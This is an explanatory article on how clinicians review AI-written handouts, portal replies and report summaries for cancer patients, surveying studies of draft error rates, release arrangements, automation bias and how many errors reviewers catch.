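# Clinician Review of AI-Written Materials for Cancer Patients

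## What the tools write and how clinician review works

Clinician review of AI-written materials is a safeguard in which a doctor, nurse or other clinician reads, corrects and approves text written by a large language model before the patient sees it. Hospitals use or are testing these models to write handouts about cancer treatments, replies to patients' messages, plain-language versions of scan reports and comments on test results. Some of these texts require a clinician's approval, while others reach the patient unreviewed, seconds after the patient asks for them.

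A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this type. A user steers the model with written instructions, called the prompt. The resulting text is fluent on almost any medical subject, and just as fluent where it is wrong, which is the main reason to have someone check it. The draft is the model's text before any clinician has changed it, and release is when the patient can first read it.

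Most of these tools are built into software that hospitals already had. The electronic health record is the hospital's digital file on a patient, with diagnoses, medications, test results, visit notes and appointments. A patient portal is the website or app where the patient reads parts of that file and writes to the care team. MyChart, a widely used American portal, comes from Epic, which also sells the record system behind it. US federal law requires health organizations to release visit notes and test results electronically without delay, according to KFF Health News. Patients therefore often read a scan report before speaking to the treating physician. *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline*, a 2026 study of oncology scan reports, links this to anxiety and to extra work for staff.

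Cancer care produces a great deal of medical text. Treatment often combines several drugs into a regimen with its own schedule and side effects, a few of which require a phone call the same night. A pathologist describes the tumor tissue, and a radiologist writes up every scan, sometimes for years. Some patients with advanced disease also have their case discussed at a molecular tumor board, a meeting where specialists look for treatments that match the tumor's genetic changes. Pretzell, Fleischhauer and colleagues write in *MyCODE* that patients usually cannot understand the written record of these meetings. Prognosis is even harder to convey. Litt, Wodzinski and colleagues (2026), in *OncoEducate*, cite earlier research in which up to 80% of patients with advanced solid tumors believed that treatment might cure them.

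Staff have little time to put all this into plain words. The meta-analysis *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* says that in most settings it is impractical for radiologists to write a second, patient-friendly report by hand. Clinicians across all specialties at BJC HealthCare and the Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis receive a combined total of more than 5 million portal messages a year, according to WashU.

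### Six kinds of text

Guidance for European oncologists groups these tools by who uses them. Whether a clinician can read the text before the patient does depends more on what the tool writes and how soon the patient expects it.

Standard handouts are the easiest to check because they describe a disease or treatment, not an individual patient. Rodler, Cei and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 generates accurate and readable patient education materials*, used an OpenAI model to produce materials from European urology guidelines for four cancers. Since nobody is waiting for such a handout, a clinician can spend an afternoon checking it and then give it to patients until the guideline changes.

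Patients wait hours rather than seconds for replies to portal messages, so a clinician can read each reply before it goes out. In St. Louis, Epic's software drafts a reply from the patient's message and relevant parts of the record, and a member of the care team edits, sends or discards it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a 2024 study at a large Dutch academic hospital, describes the process in more detail. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, sorted each message into one of four categories (general, results, medications, paperwork). Each category had its own prompt, to which the system added the message and selected facts from the chart, such as age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. GPT-4 then wrote the draft without access to the rest of the chart, so the reviewer has to add any other relevant fact that the patient did not mention.

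*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patient messages from 2023 to 2025, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. Ratings varied with the set-up in an oncology study, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), in which six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a five-point scale, Epic's built-in drafts averaged 2.95, while two hospital-managed systems, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The researchers chose the messages, each a single question without a follow-up, and did not establish whether any of the drafts were clinically safe.

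Lay versions of clinical documents restate a whole report for the patient, and a clinician can check them against the original. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, a 2026 multicenter study, breast radiologists and general practitioners did this before patients saw the texts and judged 10.5% of them potentially misleading.

In MyCODE, the oncologist attending the tumor board wrote a plain-language record for each patient, following a framework that physicians, psychologists and patient representatives had developed together. This took more than replacing hard words with easy ones. When the board had found no drug to match the tumor's genetics, the oncologist had to say so clearly without implying that no treatment of any kind was left. Of 43 patients, 33 returned the questionnaire; 63% found their text very easy to understand and another 31% rather easy.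 That is a high standard for a machine-written version to meet, though the ten patients who did not reply may have liked theirs less. Each record also took an oncologist time to write, which automation would save.

Explanations of results are shorter comments that a clinician attaches to a blood test or scan. Stanford Medicine (2025) tested a drafting tool with 10 primary care physicians for a month and then with 24 for two more months. The physician reviewed each draft and edited it where necessary before sending it. At Memorial Hermann, a health system in Houston, Epic's tool Art drafts the comment while the clinician is looking at the result, and Memorial Hermann (2026) reports more than 55,000 messages written this way. Neither program is specific to cancer. In both, review can hold back only the explanation, because under the federal rule the result may already be available to the patient.

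Apps and portals generate summaries on demand. Oracle, Epic's competitor in health records, made an AI-based portal generally available in the United States in August 2026. *Oracle Health Launches EHR-Integrated AI Assistant for Plain-Language Records* (Pennic, 2026) describes how a patient can ask about a year of cholesterol results and get an answer from the chart data. No one can approve such an answer in advance, because it is written only after the patient asks a question in their own words, and the patient expects it immediately. A summary prepared overnight, by contrast, could in principle be approved before the patient sees it.

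Chat assistants go furthest in this direction, since each reply depends on what the patient has just typed. Mayo Clinic reports that its researchers built one for prostate cancer, MedEduChat, which draws on the patient's own record. Epic offers Emmie, a chat assistant in MyChart, to patients in general. Reid Health (2026), a health system serving Indiana and Ohio, lists "What does this test result mean?" among the questions that patients can ask Emmie for an immediate response. Epic also promises immediate answers based on the patient's chart in *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026). Epic's Art can explain the same result to the same patient, but a clinician approves its explanation first, whereas nobody reads Emmie's before the patient does.

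Physicians can supervise live AI conversations. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE in the days before an urgent care visit. AMIE is a Google system that takes a medical history and suggests possible diagnoses. A physician watched every chat through screen sharing and could stop it for four reasons: a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress over the AI, potential clinical harm from the conversation, or the patient's request to stop. No chat met these criteria. Afterwards, the physician talked with the patient on the same call and corrected anything the AI had gotten wrong or made up. The physician therefore corrected errors soon after patients read them, rather than approving each message before release. This supervision also required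 one physician per conversation, which would be hard for a hospital to sustain routinely.

### OncoEducate, from input to patient

OncoEducate, a handout generator that Litt and colleagues built at the University of Pennsylvania, shows how clinician review works under favorable conditions. The clinician enters the diagnosis, the drug regimen and the treatment intent, which is either to cure the cancer or, in palliative treatment, to control the disease and its symptoms. The clinician enters nothing that identifies the patient.

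These entries go into a locked prompt, a set of instructions that stays the same for every handout. The prompt requires plain language, standard phrasing of key ideas such as treatment intent, and a section on urgent symptoms with exact thresholds, such as a fever above 100.4 °F (38 °C). It also prohibits overstating benefits. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, then writes a two-page handout in seven set sections.

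Clinician review is needed partly because the application does not look up documents and pass them to the model. The prompt includes a preference for information from American cancer organizations and the National Institutes of Health, but the model writes from what it learned in training, so this preference cannot guarantee that a sentence matches the current guideline. The developers also left the model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects word choice, at its default of 1.0. Even with a locked prompt, the program can produce two different handouts from the same three inputs, so a clinician's approval applies only to the handout reviewed.

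The Pennsylvania team dealt with the problem by approving finished handouts and reusing them. In the first phase of the pilot, six clinicians (five oncologists and one advanced practice provider) assessed handouts for nine common palliative regimens in kidney, prostate and urothelial (urinary tract lining) cancer. Each clinician read three handouts, so each handout had two readers. On seven-point scales, the median rating was 6 for usefulness and 6.5 for accessibility to patients, and the medians for five aspects of accuracy were between 6 and 7. These published ratings are for the first version of the handouts, which no patient received. The clinicians still wanted changes, so the team reworded the passages on treatment intent and cancer stage, added brand names, grouped side effects by type of treatment and made the dosing instructions more flexible. The same six clinicians then approved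 the second version.

In the second phase, patients starting one of the regimens got the matching handout on paper and electronically. Over eight weeks the team approached 21 patients, and 20 enrolled. In a survey a median of six days later, they gave the handouts a median score of 7 out of 7 for both informativeness and readability. Thirteen of the 20 (65%) correctly answered that a cure was not at all likely. Litt and colleagues compared this with 19% to 31% in an earlier survey of patients with advanced cancer.

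The comparison is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. With 20 patients, the 95% confidence interval around 65% runs from roughly 43% to 82%. Nobody asked the patients the question before they got the handout, and there was no control group, so some may have already understood their situation from their oncologist. The group was 85% white and 85% male, and all spoke English.

The larger gaps in the evidence on review are in the first phase. The clinicians rated the drafts' overall accuracy, but the pilot did not report how many errors the drafts contained or how many the clinicians noticed. The team also did not time the reviews or formally test reading level. All six clinicians were investigators in the study, which gave them some reason to hope the handouts were good, a bias that Litt and colleagues acknowledge. The pilot shows that clinicians will review such handouts and that patients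 like the result, but not how well the review caught errors.

### Three release arrangements

Under the first arrangement, review before release, a clinician reads each text, may edit it, and must approve it before the patient sees it. *Artificial intelligence in oncology* (2025), a review article, recommends that clinicians or trained staff either review AI summaries in this way or present them with their own interpretation. This arrangement covers the message drafts in St. Louis and the result comments at Stanford and Memorial Hermann, where each message is approved separately. It also covers OncoEducate, where one approval serves every patient on the regimen. The single approval saves a lot of reading, but nobody checks the handout against the person receiving it, who may have poor kidney function or take a drug that the handout does not mention. The clinician has to cover such things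 in conversation with the patient, which the developers designed the handout to supplement.

In the second arrangement, the hospital releases the text immediately and audits it afterwards. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut does this with PatientGPT, a chatbot for questions about symptoms and health records. Palmer (2026) reports in *Hospitals roll out chatbots* that a clinician monitored every conversation during the pilot. For the launch in April 2026, the plan was for clinicians to read about 20 randomly selected conversations a day, while a second AI agent judged all of them. According to HealthTech (2026), by August Hartford was on course to invite more than 1 million adults by the end of the year, and the second agent was checking whether conversations should go to a clinician.

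A fixed sample covers a smaller share of conversations as use grows. If patients held 1,000 conversations a day, a sample of 20 would cover 2% of them. Safety would then depend mostly on how well the AI agent recognizes another AI system's failures. An audit can still protect later patients, because the hospital can fix a fault once it knows about it. But it can protect a patient who has already read a faulty answer only if someone finds the error and calls before the patient acts on it.

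The third arrangement has no clinician review. When Epic released Emmie's conversational version in spring 2026, the care team could not see the transcripts, an Epic director told TechTarget in *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*. The transcripts were kept private because some patients prefer to ask a machine embarrassing questions and might stop if their oncologist could read them. Epic does test the product, using automated trials and staff who try to provoke bad answers. But this testing happens before patients use the system, so it doesn't show a hospital what the program told a particular patient, and clinicians can't correct answers they never see.

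### Release and labeling

Discussions of these tools use "disclosure" in two senses. In "review before disclosure," it means release, or making the text available to the patient. Elsewhere, it means telling the patient that AI wrote or helped write the text, which is more clearly called "labeling."

A hospital can label AI-written text without having a clinician review it, or the reverse. Oracle's portal highlights AI-generated passages and cites their sources, but no clinician approves each answer. A physician could also approve an AI-written reply and send it under their own name without mentioning the software.

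Clinician review can remove an error from the text, while a label leaves it there and warns the reader to be careful. Citations help only readers who can understand the sources. In a portal, they lead back to the medical record, which is the document the patient needed help with.

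## What goes wrong in the drafts

It helps to sort the errors in drafts into six kinds, because a reviewer finds them in different ways. Take a woman in the second week of chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery. She writes through the patient portal that she has a temperature of 101 °F (38.3 °C) and is frightened. She also asks what her pathology report means and when her next infusion is. A draft reply could fail her in any of these ways:

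| Kind of error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The draft refers to her blood thinner, which nobody prescribed | Her medication list |
| Wrong detail | It puts the next infusion a week too late | The appointment schedule |
| Omission | It leaves out the number to call at night | Knowing what such a reply should contain |
| Wrong urgency | It suggests mentioning the fever at the next visit | Her message, plus the fact that she is on chemotherapy |
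| Oversimplification | "No cancer in the three lymph nodes removed" becomes "the cancer has not spread" | The pathology report |
| Poor handling of emotion | It answers her questions and ignores her fear | Her message |

A fabrication is a statement that neither the patient's record nor medical knowledge supports, and an omission is an important fact or instruction that the text leaves out. Any of the six can be a serious error if following the text as written could harm the patient. The advice about the fever is the most dangerous here. Chemotherapy lowers the white blood cell count, so a fever may be the only early sign of an infection that can become life-threatening within hours.

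Anyone who reads the patient's message alongside the draft can see that the draft ignores her fear. The bad fever advice is just as obvious to a reviewer who knows about the chemotherapy, which the patient may not have mentioned. To spot a wrong infusion date, a reviewer has to check the schedule. Some fabrications are easy to notice because they are medically absurd, but an invented prescription for a common drug looks plausible. Omissions are also hard to spot because the draft contains no visible error.

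### False statements and wrong details

One of the most detailed counts of errors in texts for cancer patients comes from Essen University Hospital in Germany. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* (Pakull, 2026) tested whether eight open-weight models could write the kind of lay tumor board record that an oncologist had written by hand for MyCODE. A hospital can run open-weight models on its own computers, so patient data can stay in-house.

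Each model wrote from two prompts, one with only instructions and one that also included passages by the oncologist as examples of the right tone and level of detail. With the examples, all eight models' drafts were worded more like the oncologist's versions and scored as easier to read on a readability formula. A computer can calculate such scores for thousands of texts without a clinician reading any of them.

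Seven cancer specialists then checked 50 drafts against the original board protocols. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from December 2024 that had the best automatic scores, wrote two drafts for each of 25 cases, one with the examples in the prompt and one without. Of the 25 drafts written without the examples, 5 (20%) contained at least one serious error, compared with 10 of the 25 written with them (40%).

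The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few cases it could be chance. But some of the errors arose because the model copied facts, as well as style, from the prompt's examples, which makes chance a less likely explanation. One patient's tumor board had recommended evaluation for a trial aimed at the patient's mutation. The draft left this out and recommended olaparib, a cancer drug that appeared in the prompt's example but not in that patient's protocol. The reviewers marked 18 such errors in six drafts. A hospital that chose its prompt by the automatic scores would have chosen the one that produced more serious errors.

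The other large group of serious errors appeared under both prompts. Twelve drafts did not reflect what mattered clinically. For example, some explained mutations with no bearing on treatment or omitted a referral for genetic counseling. Such drafts can read well, so proofreading may not be enough. Pakull points out that finding factual errors requires comparing the draft with its source. Even so, in 52% of their ratings, the reviewers expected a draft to need little or very little editing.

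Newer models with access to the patient's record get facts wrong too. In Cao and colleagues' comparison of 51 radiation oncology messages, about 70% of the replies from the two hospital-managed systems got the "no editing" score, against about 28% of Epic's drafts. Yet one reply by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, mentioned a medication that was not in the patient's chart. Another told a patient to fast before a PSA blood test, which is used to monitor prostate cancer and requires no fasting. In one prostate cancer case, all three systems recommended repeating the PSA test every six months, a reasonable-sounding interval that only the patient's history shows to be wrong.

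These examples come from the clinicians' free-text comments. Cao and colleagues did not check every draft for errors, so the study can't provide an error rate. The six clinicians' agreement was 0.61 for empathy but only 0.25 for correctness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that gap may be legitimate disagreement about care, but it still suggests that clinicians find it harder to agree on whether a reply is correct than on whether it is empathetic, even with the record open.

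AI summaries in a British cancer app also got small details wrong. Patients use the app to log symptoms, medications, weight and temperature between visits, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from February 2025, summarizes the entries. The summaries go to clinicians, but a summary for patients would draw on the same data. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) had a second AI model score 103 summaries, then reviewed the 23 it had marked down for straying from the data. One summary gave the wrong weight. Another listed a past chemotherapy appointment as upcoming. Others described symptoms as improving or resolved without enough evidence.

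Some of the 23 summaries lost points only because the prompt required the patient's name in every sentence, so the 23 do not amount to an error rate of 22%. One published example of a wrong date, "Nov 21st" where the data had November 21, 2025, looks more like a mistake by the AI judge. All five authors work for Careology, which makes the app. Clinicians at Guy's and St Thomas' in London rated the summaries favorably, and the company says it has since fixed the problems they raised.

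### What the drafts leave out

Omissions are hard to count because someone first has to decide what the text should have contained. *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?* (Seah, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) used a reference list. A team including more than seven breast radiation oncologists had compiled it from consent forms at two academic medical centers. The list gives the known side effects for each type and site of breast radiation, how common they are, and whether they appear early or late. The researchers gave seven models 21 synthetic patient profiles and asked for the side effects of each patient's treatment.

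The best of the seven models was GPT-5.3, an OpenAI model from early 2026. On average, 79% of the side effects it listed were correct, but it named only 60% of those on the reference list. It did worst on rare effects, finding 57% of them compared with 82% of the common ones, averaged over all the prompts in the study. Many of the models missed pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. Several also listed bladder inflammation and blood in the urine, which are side effects of radiation to the pelvis. A radiation oncologist would probably notice a bladder problem in a handout on breast treatment, but to notice that pericarditis is missing, they would need to check the handout against a list, from memory or on paper.

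Asking GPT-5.3 for a longer list of side effects made its answers worse. When the researchers asked for 20 to 30, roughly the number on the reference list, the share of correct entries fell by 21 percentage points, and the model found slightly fewer of the right ones. They got much better results by giving the model the clinicians' full vocabulary of side effects and asking which ones applied. GPT-5.3 then found 87% of the relevant effects, and 90% of its entries were correct. However, clinicians have to write and maintain the vocabulary, which moves part of their work to before the draft exists. The test also used only a few invented profiles, and real charts describe radiation less tidily.

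Whether models leave things out or get them wrong also seems to depend on the stage of care. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) pooled results from 30 models on clinical tasks. For follow-up care, the models left out 30% of the decisions that the scoring guide called for and got 1% wrong. For staging, which determines how far a cancer has spread, they left out 3% and got 48% wrong. The models were giving clinical answers, not writing for patients, but if drafts for patients follow the same pattern, a reviewer should check the stated stage in a text about a new diagnosis and look for missing instructions in a follow-up plan.

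A model has many chances to leave something out when it writes a long summary. Two clinicians using *OmitEHR* (2026), software that looks for omissions, agreed on at least one omission in 24 of 25 AI-written hospital summaries.

### Urgency, simplification and tone

Errors about urgency may be the most dangerous, but there is less direct evidence on them. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) cites another study, in which oncologists rated GPT-4's answers to invented patient questions and the potential for harm came from misjudging or failing to convey the urgency of the situation. In the paper's own study, 39 of 201 drafts proposed inappropriate or premature next steps. One draft agreed to a blood test the patient had asked for, when a physician would first have asked more questions and examined the patient.

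Lee and colleagues studied replies to messages sent to primary care clinicians at Ohio State University, which Epic's tool drafted using GPT-3.5 between fall 2023 and spring 2024. Two physicians judged whether each draft built rapport, asked useful questions, gave suitable information, set out next steps and responded to emotion. They found only weaknesses in 55 drafts, only strengths in 53, and both in the rest. Information was the weakest area, with problems in 89 drafts. The most common problem was that the draft did not address what the patient wanted to know. One draft answered a question about donating a kidney with information about donating blood.

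Emotion came up less often. The physicians counted 17 drafts that acknowledged a patient's feelings inadequately or not at all and 9 that did it well. Some clinicians in the radiation oncology study had the opposite complaint, that Epic's drafts offered reassurance and supportive language without answering the question. A patient worried about a new pain near the treated area, for example, needs to know whether to come in.

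The two Ohio physicians saw only the patient's message and the draft, not the chart, and assumed that the facts the model had taken from the record were right. They could therefore count errors such as an ignored question or a cold tone, but not a wrong medication or a missing allergy.

Clinicians usually need the original document to spot oversimplification. Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) describes a Spanish study in which small open models rewrote 50 family medicine reports. All four model families sometimes removed clinical details that patients needed, and sometimes invented or altered data. In cancer care, the missing detail might be the word "palliative" or a caution that a scan cannot detect very small tumors.

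Keeping more of the original report does not reliably make an AI-written version more accurate or complete. In *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* (Ribeiro, Husson and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 wrote short summaries and full-length plain versions of 60 CT reports at the Royal Marsden, a London cancer hospital. Radiologists rated the summaries as more accurate and complete for lung cancer, but for colorectal cancer they rated the full-length versions higher on both. In total, comments from radiologists and patient representatives identified 28 incorrect statements, 10 cases of missing information and 10 of added confusion.

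A draft can also lose detail and still be too difficult. In the tumor board study, a program rated the complexity of the German texts from 1 to 7. The oncologist's versions had a median of 2.79, and the models' drafts scored between 4.10 and 4.78. Pakull suspects the models shortened the sentences without making the genetics simpler. The program was trained on general rather than medical German, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

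### Errors inherited from AI-written notes

Checking a draft against the patient's record works only if the record is right, and AI now writes part of the record too. An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to check and sign. If the clinician misses an error in the note, a patient summary based on that note will repeat it, and a second reviewer who compares the two will find that they match.

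In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes. They ran 142 consultations through the products, mostly in August 2026, and obtained 565 notes. The consultations were British primary care visits with actors as patients, American outpatient encounters and the researchers' own scenarios. One AI model searched the notes and flagged 13,678 possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute the 5,898 that seemed important enough to check, and a third settled disagreements. Of these, 618 survived, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one.

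Part of that rate comes from the test conditions. The scribes had no patient record, so they sometimes invented a name, a sex or a date that a hospital system would normally fill in. One scribe called a patient whose name was inaudible "Gemzar," the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Without invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%. Two clinicians checked separate random samples of the findings. One, a coauthor, upheld 20 of 21, and the other, who had no part in the study, upheld all 12.

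Several of these errors would cause trouble in a text for a patient. Some notes recorded planned tests as already done, including a heart tracing that the patient still had to arrange with reception. A patient who read a summary based on that note might never book the test. One scribe attributed a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother, which could change an estimate of inherited risk. In another consultation, the clinician said sudden weight gain was a warning sign that required urgent contact, but the note listed it under the instructions for routine booking. A reviewer could correct that error only by using the recording or the clinician's memory.

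Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, planted such errors in the records of 300 hospital admissions to test how often a later model repeats them. In their cancer example, a clinician writes "local recurrence unlikely" because the patient keeps asking about it, and an AI model takes this to mean that recurrence is a real possibility. For the experiment, one model rewrote a passage in each record. In one version it added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record, worded as an open possibility. A second model then summarized both versions.

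With Google's Gemma 4 as the second model, the planted diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of summaries when it was a condition that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. With five other models, the rate ranged from about 3% to 31%. The summaries almost always still described the diagnosis as possible rather than confirmed, but a patient who reads "possible recurrence" is unlikely to be reassured by that wording. Standard measures of summary quality did not change detectably, so a hospital that relied on them would have missed the problem.

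A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and considered only 14 of the planted diagnoses realistic examples of this error. Seven of the 14 reappeared, and the clinician thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. Multiplying the scribe audit's 31% by these proportions would not give a valid estimate of how many patients receive an inherited error, because the audit counted many types of error, whereas Liu and colleagues deliberately planted one type in hospital records from before AI documentation. Together the studies show that current scribes make errors and that models used later in the process can pass errors on, but no one has measured how often both happen to the same patient.

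### Why error rates differ

Published error rates vary widely. The meta-analysis *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* found errors in 7.2% of simplified reports, based on 13 studies, and clinically significant errors in 0.9%, based on only two. In Essen, 20% to 40% of drafts had a serious error. One difference is the task. Simplifying a radiology report means restating one document, while a lay tumor board record also requires the model to decide which genetic findings matter for treatment.

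Error rates also depend on the unit counted. The Essen reviewers found errors in 16% of paragraphs, but each patient receives the whole text, so the share of patients who receive at least one error may be higher. Studies also define harm differently. One counts errors with a risk of harm, another counts "clinically significant" errors, and the breast imaging study counted potentially misleading texts.

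The reviewer's standard may matter more than any of this. Fox and colleagues took 115 of their notes and had the same AI model judge the same suspected errors under two instructions. When they told it to reject every finding it could defensibly reject, it flagged 27.8% of the notes. When they told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, it flagged 96.5%. An equally strict model from another company flagged 54.8%. Fox and colleagues do not regard any of these figures as the true rate. They also showed their two clinicians 13 suspected errors that the strict panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. This suggests that the 31.3% figure is low, though the clinicians accepted nearly everything they were shown.

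The errors a model can make depend partly on which patient records it can access. In the cancer app study, one apparent dosing error arose because the model had not received the medication information that the clinician expected to see. The two hospital-managed systems in the radiation oncology study could search the hospital's record and the department's treatment database. Clinicians rated their replies as much more complete than Epic's, with a smaller advantage in correctness. Even a few added words can change a draft considerably. When Seah and colleagues added only the type or site of radiation to a patient's profile, the lists GPT-5.3 produced with and without that detail shared about half of their combined entries. Some of that change is appropriate because side effects depend on the site.

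Many of the results also come from old models. The Ohio drafts date from the GPT-3.5 era, and 35 of the 38 studies in the radiology meta-analysis used OpenAI's GPT models, most often GPT-4. Newer models are generally better, but the breast radiation study suggests that they don't fix everything. Only 15% of the entries in the lists produced by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, were correct, compared with 79% for GPT-5.3. But o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, also reached 79% and found 57% of the relevant side effects, almost as many as GPT-5.3 did about a year later. Giving either model the clinicians' list improved its results far more than that year of development had.

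None of these studies tested drafts by the strongest models available in late 2026. The scribe audit comes closest to current practice because its notes came from commercial products in June and August 2026, but the researchers could not find out which versions they were testing.

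## How many errors reviewers catch

The number of errors that reach patients depends on the reviewer as well as the model. If 100 drafts contain 20 serious errors and reviewers catch half, 10 still reach patients. The share of errors that reviewers catch, called the catch rate, is harder to measure than the error rate in the drafts because someone also has to find the errors the reviewers missed.

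### Measuring a catch rate

The most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to insert errors into correct texts, give the texts to clinicians who don't know where the errors are, and calculate the share they find. But the researchers choose the errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes. They also tend to put errors in about half of the texts and tell the clinicians to search for them, which probably keeps the clinicians more alert than a nurse working through an inbox.

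Researchers can instead leave the model's text unchanged and list its errors by comparing it with the source, such as the chart or a transcript of the consultation. They then count how many of those errors a separate reviewer finds. This tests reviewers on errors the model actually made, but experts may disagree about which missing details count as errors.

In a later audit, auditors count the errors remaining in texts that clinicians approved in ordinary work and compare that number with the count in the original drafts. This design reflects the haste and interruptions of a normal day. However, it measures only the net change, because a reviewer who removes one error and introduces another leaves the count unchanged.

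An approval rate, the share of drafts that clinicians send unchanged, can't replace any of these. Suppose clinicians approve 975 of 1,000 drafts as written and correct one error in each of the other 25. If only those 25 drafts contained an error, the clinicians caught every error. If 50 did, they caught half, and if 500 did, they caught 5%. The approval rate is 97.5% in all three cases. It also falls whenever a reviewer rewrites a greeting that contained no error.

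### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. A reviewer with this bias may approve a draft that names the wrong drug even with the correct medication list open.

The drafts' fluency makes errors easier to miss. A hurried person who gets a dose wrong may also leave a typo or a broken sentence nearby, which gives the reader a reason to slow down. But Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser point out in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) that a model's wrong answer reads much like a correct one.

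Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In the meta-analysis of simplified radiology reports, about 0.9% of texts, or about one in 110, contained a clinically significant error. After a hundred good drafts, reviewers naturally expect the next one to be good too. Fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads also reduce vigilance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning.

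A randomized trial in Pakistan shows how much bad AI advice can affect diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half were offered ChatGPT recommendations without errors, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians could ignore the advice and use other resources, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

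Physicians with the correct advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Since only half of the second group's cases contained flawed advice, performance in those cases probably fell by more than these averages suggest.

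Both groups had AI advice, so the gap between them combines the harm from wrong advice with any benefit from correct advice. The trial also tested diagnosis rather than editing. Its physicians could consult the AI but had to reach their own conclusion, whereas a reviewer starts with a finished text that needs only a click to send. That could make reviewers defer to the AI more, as could anchoring, the tendency of a first version to influence the final one. But checking a stated fact against a chart is often easier than working out a diagnosis.

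Physicians don't always defer to AI. Sánchez describes another trial, in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, while physicians with access to it scored 76%, about the same as the 74% of those without it. The physicians with access apparently left much of its good advice unused. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or design-limited studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the effect is. Automation bias is therefore a good reason for a hospital to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch, since it can't infer that rate from these studies.

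### Catch rates without software help

Clinicians who checked AI-written summaries against the full source for omissions found about half of them. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, gave three clinicians 25 documents each. The documents were consultation transcripts and hospital records, each with an AI-written summary. The clinicians highlighted anything important in the source that the summary had left out, then edited the summary. In the 38 reviews without software help, they found 50.4% of the omissions and took an average of 11.4 minutes per document.

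The three clinicians differed widely, finding 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions. With so few reviewers, replacing one could have changed the average substantially. The list of omissions is also open to dispute, because GPT-5 compiled it using one human-written summary of each document as a guide to what was important. The clinicians were clearly willing to mark things as missing, since they highlighted about 33 sentences per document, but only 15% of their highlights matched the list. Some of the omissions they "missed" may have been details that they saw and considered unimportant.

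The same clinicians removed or rewrote 47% of the fabricated sentences when they worked without help. The share they recognized as wrong was probably lower, because one clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch and would have changed many sentences without noticing an error.

Radiologists did somewhat better with shorter texts. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted 64 errors in 50 Chinese emergency reports and mixed these with 50 correct ones. Twelve radiologists read all 100. Together they found 64.8% of the errors, and 61.8% of the omissions. The best senior radiologist found 94% of the errors, and the weakest resident found 36%.

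These omissions were easier to detect than many in patient materials. A handout that never mentions fever contains no clue that something is missing, but a radiology report describes the images and then gives a conclusion, so a careful reader can compare the two. In one example, the description mentioned thickened lining and fluid in the sinuses, while the conclusion called the study normal.

Catch rates were higher for errors that radiologists had made in routine work. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, used 100 reports containing 120 errors, plus 100 without errors. Two senior radiologists caught an average of 78% of the errors, and two junior ones caught 80%. For omissions, the averages were 75% and 72%. The reports came from a hospital's file of modified reports, so the set may lack errors that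 nobody noticed. The study also excluded disputed reports and errors that could be confirmed only by rechecking the images.

Expertise made a large difference in this test. Two readers who were not physicians caught 38% of all errors and 20% of the omissions. A hospital that has administrative staff do the checking should therefore not expect them to catch as many errors as the radiologists did.

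The highest detection rates come from an older test with the same basic design as Shen's. In RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), senior radiologists caught 89.3% of 150 planted errors and attending physicians caught 80.0%. In all of these radiology studies, specialists checked a familiar type of document written for other physicians.

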